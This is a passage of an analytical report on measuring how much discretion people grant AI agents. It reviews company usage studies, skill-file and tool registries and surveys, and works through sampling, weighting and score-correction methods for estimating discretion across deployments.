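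Depending on the statistic and the end date, autonomy in Claude Code stayed flat, nearly doubled or fell. Turn length also depends on speed. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to closer to 18 minutes without the user giving the agent any less discretion. A turn may also end because the agent hands a decision back to the user. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches, though the user may have been willing to let it choose.

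Anthropic later studied about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people, attributing each decision to the user or to Claude and counting the actions Claude took after each prompt. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

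A computer can count the actions per prompt without reading anything, but the count is an imperfect substitute for a discretion score because it also rose with the user's expertise. Prompts from novices set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while prompts from experts set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. The difference persisted when the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family. Claude identified experts partly by how precisely they framed their requests. An accountant who lists the exact rules that a bookkeeping script must enforce may set off a long chain of actions while leaving the agent little to decide about what the script does.

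The kind of work changed during the study, which ran from October 2025 to April 2026. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. A mistake in a live system can do more damage than one in a draft, so agents' decisions may have become more consequential even where their share of decisions stayed the same. The study left out non-interactive use, in which programs start Claude Code without a person in the conversation. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity. Agents likely decide the most in these runs, so the published split probably understates their role in Claude Code as a whole.

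### Collaboration and delegation in the Economic Index

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The reports divide conversations into augmentation, in which the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude, and automation, in which the user delegates the task. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January 2026 edition that augmentation made up 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, in November 2025, and automation 45%. Augmentation had gained five points since the previous report and automation had lost four, so automation had previously been slightly ahead, by about 49% to 47%.

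The March edition used a week of data from February 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly both on Claude.ai and in API traffic. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the new figure for Claude.ai is 53%. It also reports a sharp fall in automation in the API data, where Anthropic had found automated use dominant in January. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified.

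The augmented share on Claude.ai rose slightly during the months in which coding agents took off, more likely because some delegation moved elsewhere than because people delegated less. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that coding was shifting from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. If users had handed over a whole coding task in most of the conversations that moved, the augmented share on Claude.ai would rise without anyone delegating less. The categories of automation and augmentation are also crude. Asking for a translation and asking for a complete app can both count as automation, though the app leaves Claude far more to decide.

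The June 2026 edition, apparently still the latest in mid-November, has a finer measure, a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme") for how much Claude had to decide on its own (Anthropic, 2026). Calculations and translations scored lowest, because the request largely fixes the answer. Apps, games and presentations scored high, because there are many acceptable ways to make them. This measure comes closest to discretion of any in the company's reports, but it is based on what happened in a conversation and doesn't separately score limits such as a budget or restricted access to files.

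Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products. About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code to make different things, and the rest remained when Anthropic compared the same kinds of task. For example, producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Better models explain only part of the difference. Among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

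This suggests that the product influences how much people delegate, or at least that people choose Claude Code when they want to delegate more. Either way, records from a chat service can't substitute for records from agents. A series based on one product would miss the increase in delegation when its users move to another.

### How much work people hand over

OpenAI has published comparable data on Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Users also gave Codex longer tasks, based on a model's estimates of how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated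 at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

Part of this growth could come from heavier use. If 1% of all requests are day-long jobs, a person who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one. Someone who sends forty has a 33% chance, even though their requests are no bigger on average. The sample was also narrow. It covered 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, and no business accounts. But heavier use alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise in five months, and people were very probably handing over larger pieces of work.

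Larger tasks don't necessarily come with more discretion. Converting 3,000 files to another format by a fixed rule might take a person all day without requiring any decisions, while choosing a product name could take an hour and be entirely a matter of judgment. Johnston and colleagues estimated only the working time. To measure discretion, a scorer would have to go back to the same requests and assess what each one left for the agent to decide.

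The study also shows how much AI companies' use of agents differs from their customers'. In one week of June, 67.4% of business users and 63.9% of individual users of Codex never had two agents working at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Nearly 29% of the staff had five or more working at once at some point that week. On 11 June, the median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

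Product names are a poor guide to what counts as an agent. In one week of June, only 60.3% of turns in Codex used an external tool, and so did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, which people think of as a chatbot. Johnston and colleagues caution that tool use is an imperfect sign of acting on someone's behalf, because some of it is part of ordinary conversation. Even so, a survey that counted every Codex turn and no ChatGPT turn would include many plain text exchanges and miss many agents.

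Anthropic has measured how long agents work at the company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Business Today's account of the study, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, adds that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Hours are therefore an unreliable unit, since a count of session time would mostly measure waiting.

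The same study suggests that a duty to review all of an agent's output could easily fail to constrain the agent. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In practice, employees built tools to monitor agents' work.

### Browser agents

Coding agents dominate the records, but people also use agents to shop, study and manage their email. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied the Comet browser from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. They had data on millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries, and used a classifier to sort all the agentic queries from a random sample of 100,000 of the agent's users. A query counted as agentic if the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, such as an email client. Web searches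 didn't count because they only retrieve information.

Productivity accounted for 36% of agentic queries, learning for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. Personal use made up 55% of queries and work 30%. These proportions differ sharply from Anthropic's API data, in which software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and shopping, sales and finance for no more than a few per cent each. The two datasets cover different products, one counts queries while the other counts tool calls, and neither represents society as a whole.

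The Comet classifier's categories come close to recording authority. They distinguish searching for a product from putting it in a basket and from buying it, and reading about stocks from trading them. A rise in the share of queries that end in a purchase would mean that people were letting agents do more consequential things. But the categories don't record how much the user leaves the agent to decide. Yang and colleagues give the example of a request to unsubscribe from all promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month, which they label as searching for emails and deleting or unsubscribing from them. "Get rid of any emails I don't need" could receive the same labels, although it leaves the agent to judge which emails the user needs.

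The study excluded business and government accounts, users who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training, and activity in private browsing mode. It also dropped the rare queries that triggered several separate calls to the browser or other applications, which may have been among the more complicated ones. Early adopters sent a disproportionate share of the remaining queries. The first group to get access made up 4.3% of users and sent 18.9% of agentic queries. People who joined after Comet opened to everyone in October made up 67.4% of users but sent 32.7% of agentic queries, partly because they had less time to send them.

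### Instructions and tools that people publish

A public record of agents' instructions would avoid the dependence on company logs, and the skill files on GitHub that Lee, Cheon and Kim collected are the nearest thing to one. They began with 3.8 million files, which 195,841 accounts had published by July 2026. After removing files they couldn't retrieve, very short or incomplete ones, those in other languages than English, those unrelated to work, and duplicates, they had 887,568. For each occupation $j$, Lee and colleagues then calculated an Agentic Adoption Index:

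$$\text{AAI}_j = \sum_{t \in T_j} w_{jt} \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \operatorname{sim}(t,s)$$

Here $T_j$ is the set of tasks in the occupation, and $w_{jt}$ is the importance of task $t$, scaled so that each occupation's weights add up to 1. $S$ is the set of all skill files, and $\operatorname{sim}(t,s)$ measures how similar in meaning the description of skill $s$ is to the statement of task $t$. The formula averages this similarity over all files for each task, then takes the weighted average over tasks. If an occupation had two tasks with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and average similarities of 0.20 and 0.10, its index would be 0.16. Actual scores run from 0.041 for oral surgeons to 0.191 for computer programmers.

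The index has a correlation of 0.469 with a measure of how far available software could speed up an occupation's tasks. This is between the correlations given earlier for technical capability and observed use. The index rises with wages in most occupations but falls with them in those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that this work may be hard to write down in advance, or that senior professionals can decide how quickly to write it down. The results were similar with skills from a separate marketplace, so they don't depend only on the habits of GitHub's users.

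Because the formula averages over all files, specialised agents barely change the result. If a dentist's task had an average similarity of 0.05, and people then published a thousand skills written for exactly that task, with a similarity of 0.9, the average would rise to only about 0.051. The index therefore measures how closely an occupation resembles published skills on average, and is a weak test of whether anyone has built an agent for a particular job.

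The calculation also omits the part of each skill file that matters most for discretion, the detailed instructions. It uses only the short description of what the skill does. Two skills for paying invoices with the same description would therefore have the same similarity to every task, even if one required approval for every payment and the other let the agent pay anything under €5,000. The files also don't show whether anyone uses a skill, or how often. Removing duplicates discards a possible clue to this, because a skill that thousands of people have copied counts once, the same as one that nobody has copied.

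The underlying files could be a better basis for a discretion index than the published formula. A scorer could read the instructions in the body of each file, mark what the agent may decide and which checks apply, and compute a discretion score much as for a law. The score would miss some limits, because users can also restrict an agent through permission settings outside the file. Published instructions also come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and companies have good reasons to keep the instructions for their most valuable or sensitive work private.

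*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines a different public record, 177,000 tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. An agent's tools determine what it can act on. An agent without a payment tool, for instance, can't pay anyone, whatever its instructions. The paper presents monitoring tools as a way to see agents' "action space" that complements platform studies and interviews. If payment tools became much more common, that would suggest people could grant agents more authority over money. Whether they had done so would depend on who connected the tools and what limits they set.

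### Asking the people who run agents

Surveys can cover deployments that no single AI company sees, and researchers can use them to ask directly about approval rules. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews with people who build and run agents. The cases include insurance claims and customer care. According to Anthropic's summary, the paper found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. However, many respondents skipped questions. Only 111 gave the stage of deployment, and only 35 gave the number of users, so any attempt to weight these agents by how many people they serve would have to rely on those 35 answers.

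Anthropic has also surveyed its customers, and the June edition of its Economic Index links answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of their use. Respondents estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and nearly six in ten expected that share to be higher in a year. These answers measure what people think AI can do. Anthropic notes that the respondents don't represent the general population, since roughly 30% of them work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around it. Such interviews can explain why a firm lets an agent act alone, but they can't show how many firms do.

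An official business survey can start from a better sample, because a statistical office can draw it from a register of firms, including those that have never dealt with a particular AI company. Asking whether a business uses AI agents would measure only adoption, so to measure discretion the survey would have to ask what agents may spend, send or change without a person's approval, and who can alter those limits.

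### Coverage of the sources

The sources overlap and also leave large gaps. The same person might publish a skill file on GitHub, run it in Claude Code and answer Anthropic's survey, so adding up the sources would count some deployments several times. A bank that runs a freely available model on its own computers and publishes nothing would not appear in any of the company logs.

| Source | Unit | Period | What it scores | Whom or what it misses |
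|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API study | Tool call | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Autonomy exercised, risk and apparent safeguards | Agents on other companies' models; later review by customers' staff |
| Anthropic, Claude Code study | Turn or session | September 2025 to February 2026 | Discretion granted (auto-approval); autonomy exercised (turn length, interruptions) | Other agents; most work outside software |
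| Anthropic, coding sessions | Interactive session | October 2025 to April 2026 | Autonomy exercised: who made which decisions | Sessions that programs start without a person |
| Anthropic, Economic Index | Conversation | November 2025 to spring 2026 | Collaboration or delegation; later, how much Claude decides | People who use other companies' AI |
| Johnston and colleagues | User or request | November 2025 to June 2026 | Use: task size, parallel agents, running time | Other companies' users; business accounts in the task-size data |
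| Wilmers and colleagues | Hour of work | To August 2026 | Use: agents' hours against employees' hours | Every company except Anthropic |
| Yang and colleagues | Query | July to October 2025 | Use: subject and type of action | Business and government accounts; private browsing; people who opted out |
| Lee and colleagues | Skill file | Files public in July 2026 | What people built, by similarity to occupational tasks | Private files; files not in English; actual use |
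| *How are AI agents used?* | Public tool | Published 2026 | What agents could act on | Private tools; limits that users set |
| *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | Product | 2025 | Autonomy and approval gates by design | Agents that firms build for themselves; each user's own limits |
| *Measuring Agents in Production* | Survey response or interview | Published 2025 | Practitioners' accounts of their agents | People outside its 306 responses and 20 interviews |

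## How could a sample stand for millions of deployments?

A statistician who wanted a society-wide figure would have to score a sample of AI agents and estimate the rest from it, because she couldn't read every agent's instructions. Pollsters do this with voters, but they agree on what one voter is and have electoral rolls or telephone numbers to draw from. The statistician would first have to decide what counts as one agent, and she would find no list that covers them all.

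### Calls, sessions and deployments

Some records of agents count tool calls, and others count sessions, which are continuous stretches of work that can contain thousands of calls. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of the work that cloud-based coding agents did on GitHub, contains about 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 for each session with a non-empty log. File operations such as viewing and editing make up 39.9% of the calls, and shell commands make up another 37.4%. A scorer who read a random call would usually see only a small step of this kind and learn little about what the user had left for the agent to decide.

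Sessions show more, but they don't correspond one-to-one with tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that one task may take several sessions and one session may combine several tasks. Counting sessions also counts frequent users more than once. Anthropic's coding study, for instance, had about 1.7 sessions per person.

Another possible unit is the configured agent, a set of instructions saved for reuse. The skill files on GitHub come close, but the accounts in that collection had published about 19 files each. One agent can draw on a dozen skills, and a thousand people can run the same one. If programmers split their instructions into smaller files, the count would rise without anyone delegating more.

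The choice of unit can reverse the impression a dataset gives. *How are AI agents used?* separates tools that change something, for example by sending an email, from tools that only read or analyse. Tools that change something make up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, make up 14% of published tools and 45% of downloads. The share of published tools describes what developers build, while downloads are a closer measure of what people use.

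The deployment remains the best unit for a series on discretion, but the series needs a rule for what counts as one deployment. Suppose a company gives 5,000 employees the same assistant, which has a discretion score of 0.2, and a hundred other firms each run one agent that scores 0.6. If the assistant counts as one deployment, the average score is about 0.60. If it counts as 5,000, the average is 0.21. A sensible rule would count one deployment if the company sets the instructions and permissions centrally, and 5,000 if each employee sets their own.

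### Correcting for busy agents

Even with a clear unit, the available records may oversample some deployments, as Anthropic's sample of tool calls did with coding agents. The effect can be large. If 90 deployments make 10 calls each at an autonomy level of 3, and 10 deployments make 1,000 calls each at a level of 6, the average level is 5.75 over calls but 3.3 over deployments.

The average over calls correctly describes a typical action. To describe a typical deployment, the statistician has to give less weight to records that had a better chance of selection. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard method in 1952. Their estimate of a total is

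$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is the score of unit $i$, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection. If a deployment can turn up in the sample several times, the expected number of times takes the place of $\pi_i$. A one-in-a-hundred sample of calls from the example would work out as follows:

| | Quiet deployments | Busy deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 | 10 |
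| Calls made by each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Autonomy level | 3 | 6 |
| Expected calls in the sample | 9 | 100 |
| Weight of each sampled call | 10 | 0.1 |
| Sum of weights | 90 | 10 |

The weights add up to the true number of deployments, and the weighted average is (90 × 3 + 10 × 6) / 100, or 3.3.

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate remains imprecise. Nine calls carry 90% of the weight, so chance differences among them largely determine the result. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100² / 901, or about 11, so the 109 sampled calls estimate the average over deployments only about as precisely as 11 equally weighted calls would. Sampling deployments directly and then reading a few calls from each would be far more efficient.

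Both approaches require the statistician to know which calls belong to the same deployment. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it couldn't easily make this correction for its own sample. Grouping the calls by customer account would help only partly, since one customer can run many deployments.

Sampling at a single moment creates a similar bias. An agent that runs all year is about 35,000 times as likely to be active at a random moment as one that runs for fifteen minutes. An unweighted snapshot therefore measures the stock of discretion. Estimating the flow from snapshots would require weighting each deployment by the inverse of its duration.

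### Why nobody has a complete list

Weighting can correct for deployments that had only a small chance of being selected, but not for those that had none. A deployment has no chance of being selected if it is missing from the sampling frame, the list from which the statistician draws the sample.

An AI company's logs miss agents on competitors' models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Firms can also lose track of their own agents. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners almost unanimously called for an inventory that shows which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One worried that people were creating thousands of agents without clear accountability.

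Public lists can be narrower than they look. *AgentLogs* covers several companies' coding agents, but GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of its 554,496 workflow runs. An average from this dataset would therefore mostly describe one product's users, even though the models behind the sessions are more varied. Claude models ran 56.4% of sessions and GPT models 17.5%, while a quarter of sessions have no recorded model.

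Catalogues of agents have a different problem, because their compilers search for interesting cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* started with 95 candidates from AI-assisted searches and screened them against its criteria. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026) lists 139 public repositories related to research agents, and cautions that estimating how common working agents are would require an explicit sampling frame. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public reports of agents' failures, so its counts depend on who publishes, and a single research site supplies the largest block of records. People also seldom report safeguards that worked, so a sample of incidents would poorly show how tightly principals usually constrain their agents.

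*How are AI agents used?* covers a larger set of public tools, but only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that offer them have download data. Download counts miss tools that run remotely and copies that a company has stored for reuse. They also overstate use by programmers. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but only 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a registry of tools for AI agents.

Any list of agents would also go out of date quickly. Hidiroglou (2025), in *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada*, explains that statistical offices must continually update their sampling frames because the population of businesses keeps changing. Agents can appear and disappear much faster than firms. A register of long-running agents may be feasible, but short errands would have to be sampled from logs that record them as they happen.

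### Combining overlapping lists

Statisticians have combined incomplete lists for decades. *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources* (Lohr, 2025) describes how telephone pollsters began to sample landlines and mobile phones separately because neither list reached everyone. People with both kinds of phone could enter either sample, so the pollsters had to avoid counting them twice.

Some deployments likewise use models from two providers, A and B. The statistician can sample each provider's customers and divide the total into three parts:

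$$\hat{T} = \hat{T}_{A\,\text{only}} + \alpha\,\hat{T}^{(A)}_{\text{both}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{T}^{(B)}_{\text{both}} + \hat{T}_{B\,\text{only}}$$

Each sample gives its own estimate for the deployments that use both providers, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on A's estimate. Suppose A's sample implies 30,000 deployments that use only A and 20,000 that use both, while B's sample implies 16,000 that use only B and 24,000 that use both. With $\alpha$ at one half, the shared estimate is 22,000 and the total is 68,000. Adding the two lists would give 90,000. The same formula applies to discretion scores.

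The statistician only needs to know whether each sampled deployment could also have come from the other company's list. She can ask the customer this, without matching individual records between the companies. If the two estimates for the shared group differ by more than chance would explain, as 20,000 and 24,000 might, at least one sample is biased. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both companies' records could be wrong in the same direction.

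The overlap can also help estimate how many deployments are missing from both lists. About 55% of B's 40,000 deployments are also on A's list. If A's 50,000 deployments are the same share of all deployments, the total is about 91,000, and about 23,000 are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world* (Lohr, 2022) includes it among the methods that fit within the multiple-frame approach.

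The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a deployment's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful for AI agents. A bank that runs only its own copy of an open-weight model has no chance of being on either list, so the estimate would leave it out. Exclusive contracts would instead reduce the overlap between the lists and make the hidden population look larger than it is.

A better option is to combine the logs with a sampling frame that covers nearly everyone. For agents in business, this could be an official register of firms. The statistical office would draw a sample of firms, ask each for an inventory of its agents, and score a random selection of those agents. A household survey could do the same for personal agents. These surveys cost much more per deployment than logs, so the office might use logs for the deployments they cover and surveys for the rest.

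The savings depend on accurate logs. Suppose a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen deployments covers the whole population and a provider's logs cover half of it. If the logs replaced the survey for their half, a condition that Lohr gives implies that the combination would be worse than the survey alone once the bias in the logs exceeded about 4.5% of a standard deviation. If discretion scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, that would be 0.011 points. A scoring model that missed a common type of constraint could easily introduce a larger bias.

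### Rare deployments with high stakes

A sample can represent ordinary deployments well and still contain very few of the most consequential ones. If high-stakes deployments are 0.1% of the population, a simple random sample of 10,000 will include about ten. The standard error of that count is roughly the square root of ten, or about 30% of the count, so a rise from ten to thirteen the next year would be indistinguishable from chance. Reducing the error to 5% would take about 400 high-stakes cases, which would require a sample of about 400,000.

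Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose a frame of one million deployments includes 1,000 with permission to move large sums of money. A simple random sample of 10,000 would include only about ten of these. The statistician could instead score 500 of them and 9,500 of the other 999,000. Each high-stakes deployment would then have a weight of 2, and each of the others about 105. If scores within the high-stakes group have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the group's average falls from about 0.08 with ten cases to under 0.01 with 500. The estimate for the other deployments becomes only about 3% less precise.

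The groups must be based on information available before scoring, such as the agent's tools or its owner's industry, and some deployments will be put in the wrong group. A high-stakes agent that the frame lists as ordinary would count as 105 agents if it entered the sample. This would not bias the estimate over repeated samples, but it could cause a false jump in a single year. The jump would be larger in a total that also weighted agents by their stakes.

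Deployments vary widely in size. Of the 35 in *Measuring Agents in Production* with reported numbers of users, 42.9% had hundreds, while 25.7% had between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. A simple random sample of deployments could easily miss the largest ones. When size varies continuously, the statistician can instead make each deployment's chance of selection proportional to its size.

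Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, combines size and risk in a system that measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it gives each item a sampling weight:

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

Here $C_j$ is how many times people saw the item, and $s_j$ is a model's estimate of its risk. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small number $\varepsilon$ gives every item on the list some chance of selection. An item's chance in each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The estimate corrects for that chance.

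For AI agents, $C_j$ could be the number of payments an agent makes. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an agent with 1,000 payments and a risk score of 0.5 would be 5,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10 payments and a score of 0.01. A poor risk score would mostly make the estimate less precise, not biased, because the score affects only which agents enter the sample. But if the second agent were drawn, it would count 5,000 times as much as the first in an estimate of the average deployment. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise using the smallest $\gamma$ that still yields enough rare cases, and found that results deteriorated sharply when $\gamma$ was much above 2.

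They also found that the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Incident reports may be an equally poor guide to how common risky deployments are.

### Errors in the scores

A larger sample reduces error from chance, but not error from a scoring model that is consistently wrong. If the model scores deployments 0.05 too low on average, the estimate will be 0.05 too low whether the sample has ten thousand deployments or ten million. The larger sample may mislead readers more, because its narrower margin of error doesn't include the bias.

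People can measure the bias by scoring a random subsample themselves. Suppose the model scores 100,000 deployments and the mean is 0.30. Human coders then score 500 others, chosen at random from the same population, and their scores are on average 0.05 higher than the model's for the same deployments. The corrected mean is 0.35. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula, which for discretion scores is

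$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - m_j)$$

where $m$ is a machine score, $h$ is a human score, $N$ is the number of deployments with only a machine score, and $n$ is the number that people checked. Survey statisticians already used this calculation for averages under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regressions and other statistics.

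The standard error has one part for each sample:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{h-m}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{N}}$$

If the differences between human and machine scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the machine scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is √(0.15²/500 + 0.20²/100,000), or about 0.0067. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.337 to 0.363. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 checked cases, so scoring another million deployments by machine would barely narrow the interval.

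The machine scores still make the estimate more precise. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 500 human scores alone would give a standard error of about 0.011. The coders would need to score nearly 1,400 deployments to match the precision of the combined method.

A poor scoring model can make the combined estimate less precise than the human scores alone. In the example, this would happen if the differences had a standard deviation of 0.30, because the correction would then vary more than the human scores. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the machine scores by a factor, $\lambda$, in both parts of the formula. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the method unchanged, and setting it to 0 uses only the human scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model is biased.

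The correction treats human scores as the truth, so it can't remove the coders' own errors. Some distinctions are hard even for experts. *How are AI agents used?* reports that human validators agreed fairly well on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, with a kappa of 0.7. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) They agreed much less on whether a tool was general-purpose, with a kappa of 0.3. Pinterest takes the majority view of three people when it tests its labelling model, which reduces individual mistakes but not shared misunderstandings.

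False alarms are a particular danger with rare categories. Suppose 1,000 of a million deployments can take some irreversible action. A model that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will report 900 real cases and 999 false ones. It would put their share at 0.19%, nearly twice the true 0.1%. If the statistician knows both error rates, she can subtract the expected false alarms and adjust for the missed cases:

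$$\theta = \frac{\theta_m - f}{r - f}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the share the model reports, $f$ is its false-alarm rate, and $r$ is the proportion of real cases it detects. In the example, the formula gives the correct 0.1%, but if she believed the false-alarm rate was 0.15%, it would give about 0.04%. Measuring such a low false-alarm rate requires many checks, since 5,000 harmless deployments would produce only about five false alarms.

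The coders also have to check a random subsample of the actual sample, using the same selection weights, because a model that performs well on convenient test cases may make different mistakes on unusual deployments. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on subsamples drawn with the same design as the main sample.

### Who can see the records

Several parties each hold some of the information needed to score a deployment. The AI provider may have the agent's instructions and the tool calls that pass through its servers. The firm that runs the agent knows the spending limit and who approves payments. A bank or email service knows what the agent did there. An outside statistician may have access to none of it.

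Privacy rules also restrict what a provider's own staff can read. Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying API data by hand, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. Internal data may differ from customers' data, so these checks are a weak substitute for 500 randomly chosen cases. The company also excluded groups of actions that involved too few tool calls or customers. This protects customers but removes the rare uses a statistician would most want to sample.

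Commercial secrecy also limits access, since an agent's instructions can reveal how a company sets prices or decides which claims to pay. Pinterest keeps the actual rates of sensitive violations confidential and mostly publishes relative changes. If AI companies reported discretion the same way, readers could see that one company's figure had risen by 10%, but they couldn't add it to another company's.

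The law gives outside researchers only limited help. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this generally doesn't cover an AI company's API logs. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Most entries will describe a provider's product, not each customer's deployment, although public authorities will also have to register their own use of these systems. National statistical offices have stronger powers. In many countries, firms must answer official surveys, and the law protects the confidentiality of their answers.

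A company could also run the statistician's sampling and scoring rules on its own computers and return only the results. Lohr notes that organisations that won't share individual records may still share summary statistics, which are enough to combine overlapping lists. For each group of deployments, the company would report the estimated number of deployments, the total discretion score and the standard errors. An auditor with access to a random subsample would have to check the scores, since the company might benefit from a low figure.

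In the UK, the government's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England have started with public data. Their trial monitors the tools that *How are AI agents used?* studied. In that paper's data, the number of servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The paper suggests using such trends to decide where to request interviews and usage data.

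## How should deployments be weighted by stakes or economic value?

A sampling weight corrects for how likely a deployment was to enter the sample. After that correction, an agent that picks songs for a party still counts as much as one that approves mortgages, unless the statistician also multiplies each deployment's sampling weight by a stake weight. If she samples half of the mortgage agents and decides that each should count 100 times as much as a song-picking agent, each mortgage agent in her sample counts as much as 200 song-picking agents in the population.

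Nobody appears to have published stake weights for AI agents, so the candidate weights are design proposals. Most of the evidence on how weights behave comes from political science.

### What each weight would count

In an invented example covering one month, a coding agent rebuilds a company's website, a lending agent decides on small-business loans, and a care agent arranges home visits for someone's elderly father.

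| Weight | Coding agent | Lending agent | Care agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computing used | €900 | €20 | €2 |
| Wage cost of the human time replaced | €6,000 | €1,600 | €0 |
| Money handled | €0 | €2,000,000 | €800 |
| People affected | 2,000 | 60 | 2 |
| Possible loss | €10,000 | €500,000 | No market price |
| Irreversible actions | 0 | 25 | 3 |

The coding agent ranks first when agents are weighted by computing, wages or people affected, while the lending agent ranks first when they are weighted by money, possible loss or irreversibility. The care agent never ranks first, although a mistake could leave a sick man without help.

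Weighting deployments equally requires only a count of them and describes the typical grant of authority, but rapid growth in the number of trivial agents can hide changes in the authority given to important ones.

Computing would be the easiest weight to collect, because AI companies already meter it to bill their customers. But it measures effort rather than stakes. The lending agent may process only a few pages before it refuses a loan that a shop needs to survive, while the coding agent uses far more computing to test page layouts. If next year's model does the same job with half the computing, the weight also halves, even though the job hasn't changed. Computing is a better unit when it is the resource the agent allocates, for instance among research experiments.

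To calculate a wage weight, the statistician would multiply the hours a person would have needed by that person's hourly pay. A model could estimate the hours, as in OpenAI's study of Codex, and official earnings statistics could supply the pay. The result is in euros, so it is easy to compare with the rest of the economy. However, the care agent would get a weight of zero if a daughter used to make the arrangements unpaid. So would agents that took over other unpaid work, such as choosing a child's school, objecting to a planning application or running a residents' association. The statistician could instead use what a professional would charge. Six hours at €20 would give the care agent a weight of €120, still only a fiftieth of the coding agent's. Wage weights are also too low for important decisions that take little time, and the same decision gets a lower weight in a country where pay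 is low.

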